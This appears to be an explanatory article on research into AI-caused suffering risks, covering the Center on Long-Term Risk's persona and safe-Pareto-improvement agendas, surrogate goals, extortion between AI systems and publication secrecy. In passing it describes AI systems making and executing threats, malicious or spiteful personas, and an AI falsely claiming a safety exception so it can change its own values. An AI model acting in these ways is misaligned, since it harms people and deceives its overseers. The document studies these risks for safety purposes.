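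In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the staff say they used to concentrate on suffering caused by conflict but now also consider AI systems that would create suffering without it, so they pay more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness. They want research that would help in many scenarios, because nobody can study the future systems directly and no single path to catastrophe seems especially likely to them. In mid-2026 the center narrowed this work to malevolent personas.

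Research on malice is also relevant to executed threats, because a spiteful AI, like the vengeful agents described earlier, might think it worthwhile to punish even a distant target.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other research stream, on safe Pareto improvements, continues the earlier work on conflict, but very limited staff time has held it back. Of the eight fellows who joined the Center's 2026 summer program, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy for s-risks. On its *Research* page, the Center describes Clifton's agenda as still influential but a list of priorities from the same year as outdated. Conflict between AI systems, including threats, is still one of the two main reasons for the Center's work, but no longer gets most of the effort.

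### What the Center asks of AI developers

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes how developers might accidentally rule out these improvements. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each sees the other's commitment only after a delay. Both could commit to 60% before noticing the conflict. DiGiovanni wants developers to keep their AI systems from making such commitments too early.

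Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and expects it to add very little risk. But an AI with another reason to change its values would have an incentive to claim that the exception applied.

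When an AI gets its surrogate goal also matters. A company that sets the AI's demands itself and adds the goal later may be tempted to make the AI bargain harder, because the company doesn't care about the threatened harm. An AI that already has the goal when it sets its demands does care about that harm. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if they come before all other bargaining commitments.

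Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is a simulated war. Two AI systems bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war they would have fought and accept its result. Anyone worried about simulated minds would need the simulation to be too crude to contain any.

DiGiovanni concedes that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use such methods without being told to. The case for acting now is that they might not, and the possible harm is so large that this risk may be unacceptable. Attempts to help could have bad side effects, so the plan is to test current models for unambiguous mistakes instead of trying to change how they bargain in general.

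A small part of this work is specifically about acausal dealings. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk summarised its internal research on how people overseeing an AI could prevent high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. The summaries were for other researchers on acausal safety, and one publicly described ways AI systems might need to be wiser to avoid such mistakes.

### Whether humane values make an AI a target

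A threat to create suffering doesn't work on an AI that only wants paperclips. Making an AI care about suffering might therefore expose it to such threats. Some people who worry about s-risks are most concerned about AI systems that are nearly but not fully aligned with human values, since these might care enough to be worth threatening. One participant in an online discussion thought that even an AI that only appeared to have humane values could be threatened, because threateners act on what they believe about a target.

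An AI indifferent to suffering could still threaten others, and it would not object to causing suffering as a side effect of its projects. An AI that cared about suffering would be reluctant to cause it. Taylor adds that an AI whose goals fully matched its operator's would want to remove traits like vengefulness if the operator disliked them. Baumann argues by symmetry that, other things being equal, having one more agent that won't make threats matters about as much as having one fewer that can be threatened.

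Yudkowsky suggests withholding a full description of human values from early AI systems. Another suggestion is to train early systems to think only about the short term, or to stop them from modelling distant superintelligences. The ban on modelling them matches Yudkowsky's advice that people shouldn't think about distant blackmailers in detail, and an AI might find this easier than people do if its designers built in the limit. The limit would have to keep working as the AI became more capable, and it would also rule out beneficial acausal trade.

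### Whether hating suffering creates the incentive

In a LessWrong discussion, one participant claimed that almost all s-risks occur because some civilizations hate suffering, since a threatener would otherwise have no reason to create suffering minds. If so, people who care only about suffering should be at best indifferent to humanity's survival, and they might do harm by gaining influence or resources.

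The participant nevertheless guessed that mature civilizations of this kind reduce s-risk overall. Young civilizations that hate suffering probably already provide much of the incentive for threats, but they have almost no power to prevent suffering. As they mature, they gain that power, and if they behave sensibly, they add little further incentive. They could also bargain with others, perhaps acausally, to reduce suffering elsewhere.

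In a simple model, another civilization that hates suffering can mean more threats or fewer, depending on how common such civilizations already are. Suppose there are 100 civilizations, and every one that is indifferent to suffering threatens every one that hates it. If 10 hate suffering, there are 10 × 90 = 900 threats. If an eleventh comes to hate suffering, it receives 89 threats but no longer makes the 10 it would have made, so the total rises to 979. The total keeps rising until half the civilizations hate suffering, when it reaches 2,500, and then it falls. This count leaves out any suffering that the civilizations that hate it prevent. It also assumes that threateners expect those civilizations to give in, and one known to refuse would add no threats.

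Another participant thought it was too early to answer, because people know too little about decision theory and ethics, and that it would be better to keep civilization going until it can work out the answer. If a well-designed AI found that mature civilizations that hate suffering cause more of it, it could decide that ours shouldn't become one. The first participant accepted that moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone already committed to a suffering-focused view. Waiting also has a drawback if threateners commit early, since they would respond to the values a civilization seems likely to adopt, before it has settled on any.

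The first participant concluded that even people who care mainly about suffering might do better to spread a strong commitment to resisting extortion than to spread concern about suffering. This conclusion doesn't depend on settling the dispute. The participant thought spreading that commitment was less urgent than making AI safe, since a safe AI could deal with extortion later.

### Malice, near misses and extinction

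Executed threats also compete for attention with other dangers. *Choosing a research topic is a whole research project in itself* argues that current AI governance neglects people with dangerous intentions who gain access to very capable AI. It proposes judging such people by what they want, how willing they are to act on it and what resources they have. Malice can cause suffering under fewer conditions than an executed threat, because a sadist with the means to cause suffering can do so without a demand, a refusal or a failure of prediction.

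As researchers get better at aligning AI, the systems that still go wrong may be near misses, with goals closer to the intended ones. Sotala and Gloor's third kind of s-risk comes from this kind of small mistake. A nearly aligned AI might also care enough about suffering to be worth threatening. Alignment research could therefore increase some s-risks while reducing others, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A suffering-focused researcher who raised this problem proposed combining alignment work with measures aimed specifically at s-risks rather than stopping it, since companies would try to align their AI anyway. The researcher thought alignment researchers were best placed to find these measures because they know the most about how AI systems work.

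People who worry mainly about extinction think the effort should go toward preventing it. One reviewer of Clifton's agenda agreed that conflict and executed threats are the most plausible route to s-risks, and considered the agenda a sensible priority for anyone who thinks s-risks are far worse than extinction. For everyone else, the reviewer thought it more promising to work on the problem of AI that doesn't care about people, which seems more likely and easier to address with technical work. The participant who discussed extortion resistance guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the known measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, s-risks would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction to deserve the same effort.

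It is also unclear how much difference bargaining research would make. If a method of avoiding conflict benefits everyone, capable AI systems should find it themselves. In their work on conflict, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give reasons why some wouldn't, but DiGiovanni expects most to use safe Pareto improvements, which limits what the research can achieve. The research matters most if early mistakes, such as hasty commitments, persist after AI systems have become wise enough to regret them.

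The Center's work on personas is partly a response to this competition. Warncke, Riché and Tan argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. But the threatener with 1,000 targets made threats to get paperclips, not out of malice. Research on malice would do little about an AI like that, so the kind of threat behind the 2020 statement is left mostly to the understaffed work on safe Pareto improvements.

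### Why researchers publish little

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that learning about threats can make them more likely. One worry is who will read the research, including AI systems that learn from published text. The research might help an AI that reads it avoid a conflict but do nothing for those that don't, and people who work on s-risks disagree about whether that would be an improvement. Some think simulations of conflict are so dangerous that nobody should publish the code without consulting others first. In 2020 a commenter on the foundation's plans warned that some public writing "might inspire riskier content", depending on how it was framed, and offered private feedback to anyone who wanted to write about the subject.

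Detailed public descriptions of acausal threats might help create targets if a target has to understand a threatener well before a threat can work. Yudkowsky doubted that any human could understand enough, so the worry applies mostly to future AI systems. Some people also fear that discussing s-risks openly could encourage readers who conclude that it would be better if everyone died. Others who work on s-risks call this fear greatly exaggerated and say the suffering-focused people they know care a lot about cooperating with people who hold other values.

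Some of the silence has more ordinary causes. Taylor wrote that outsiders were interested in helping but had few problems they could take up. The measurement agenda was partly meant to define tests that people could run without knowing the Center's scenarios in depth.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the work. The 2024 theorem on programs that renegotiate assumes that agents commit independently, which would often be false in a race to commit. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but readers can't check that. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that others who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly share its enthusiasm for safe Pareto improvements. Agreement within a small group that reads the same private documents is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the conclusion separately.

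The Center has tried to involve more people in its work without publishing everything. In February 2026 it invited outsiders to a workshop on its proposals for AI companies. Participants urged the Center to clarify basic concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behavior, and both became part of the April agenda. In August it planned to run a four-week course for people considering work on AI conflict.

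Publication also exposes mistakes. In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the algorithms in the 2024 paper needs reworking because it unconditionally offers the other side a fallback outcome, which invites exploitation. Anyone can check this against the paper, but much of the Center's research on whether a measure against s-risks might backfire is unpublished, so outsiders can't look for similar mistakes there.
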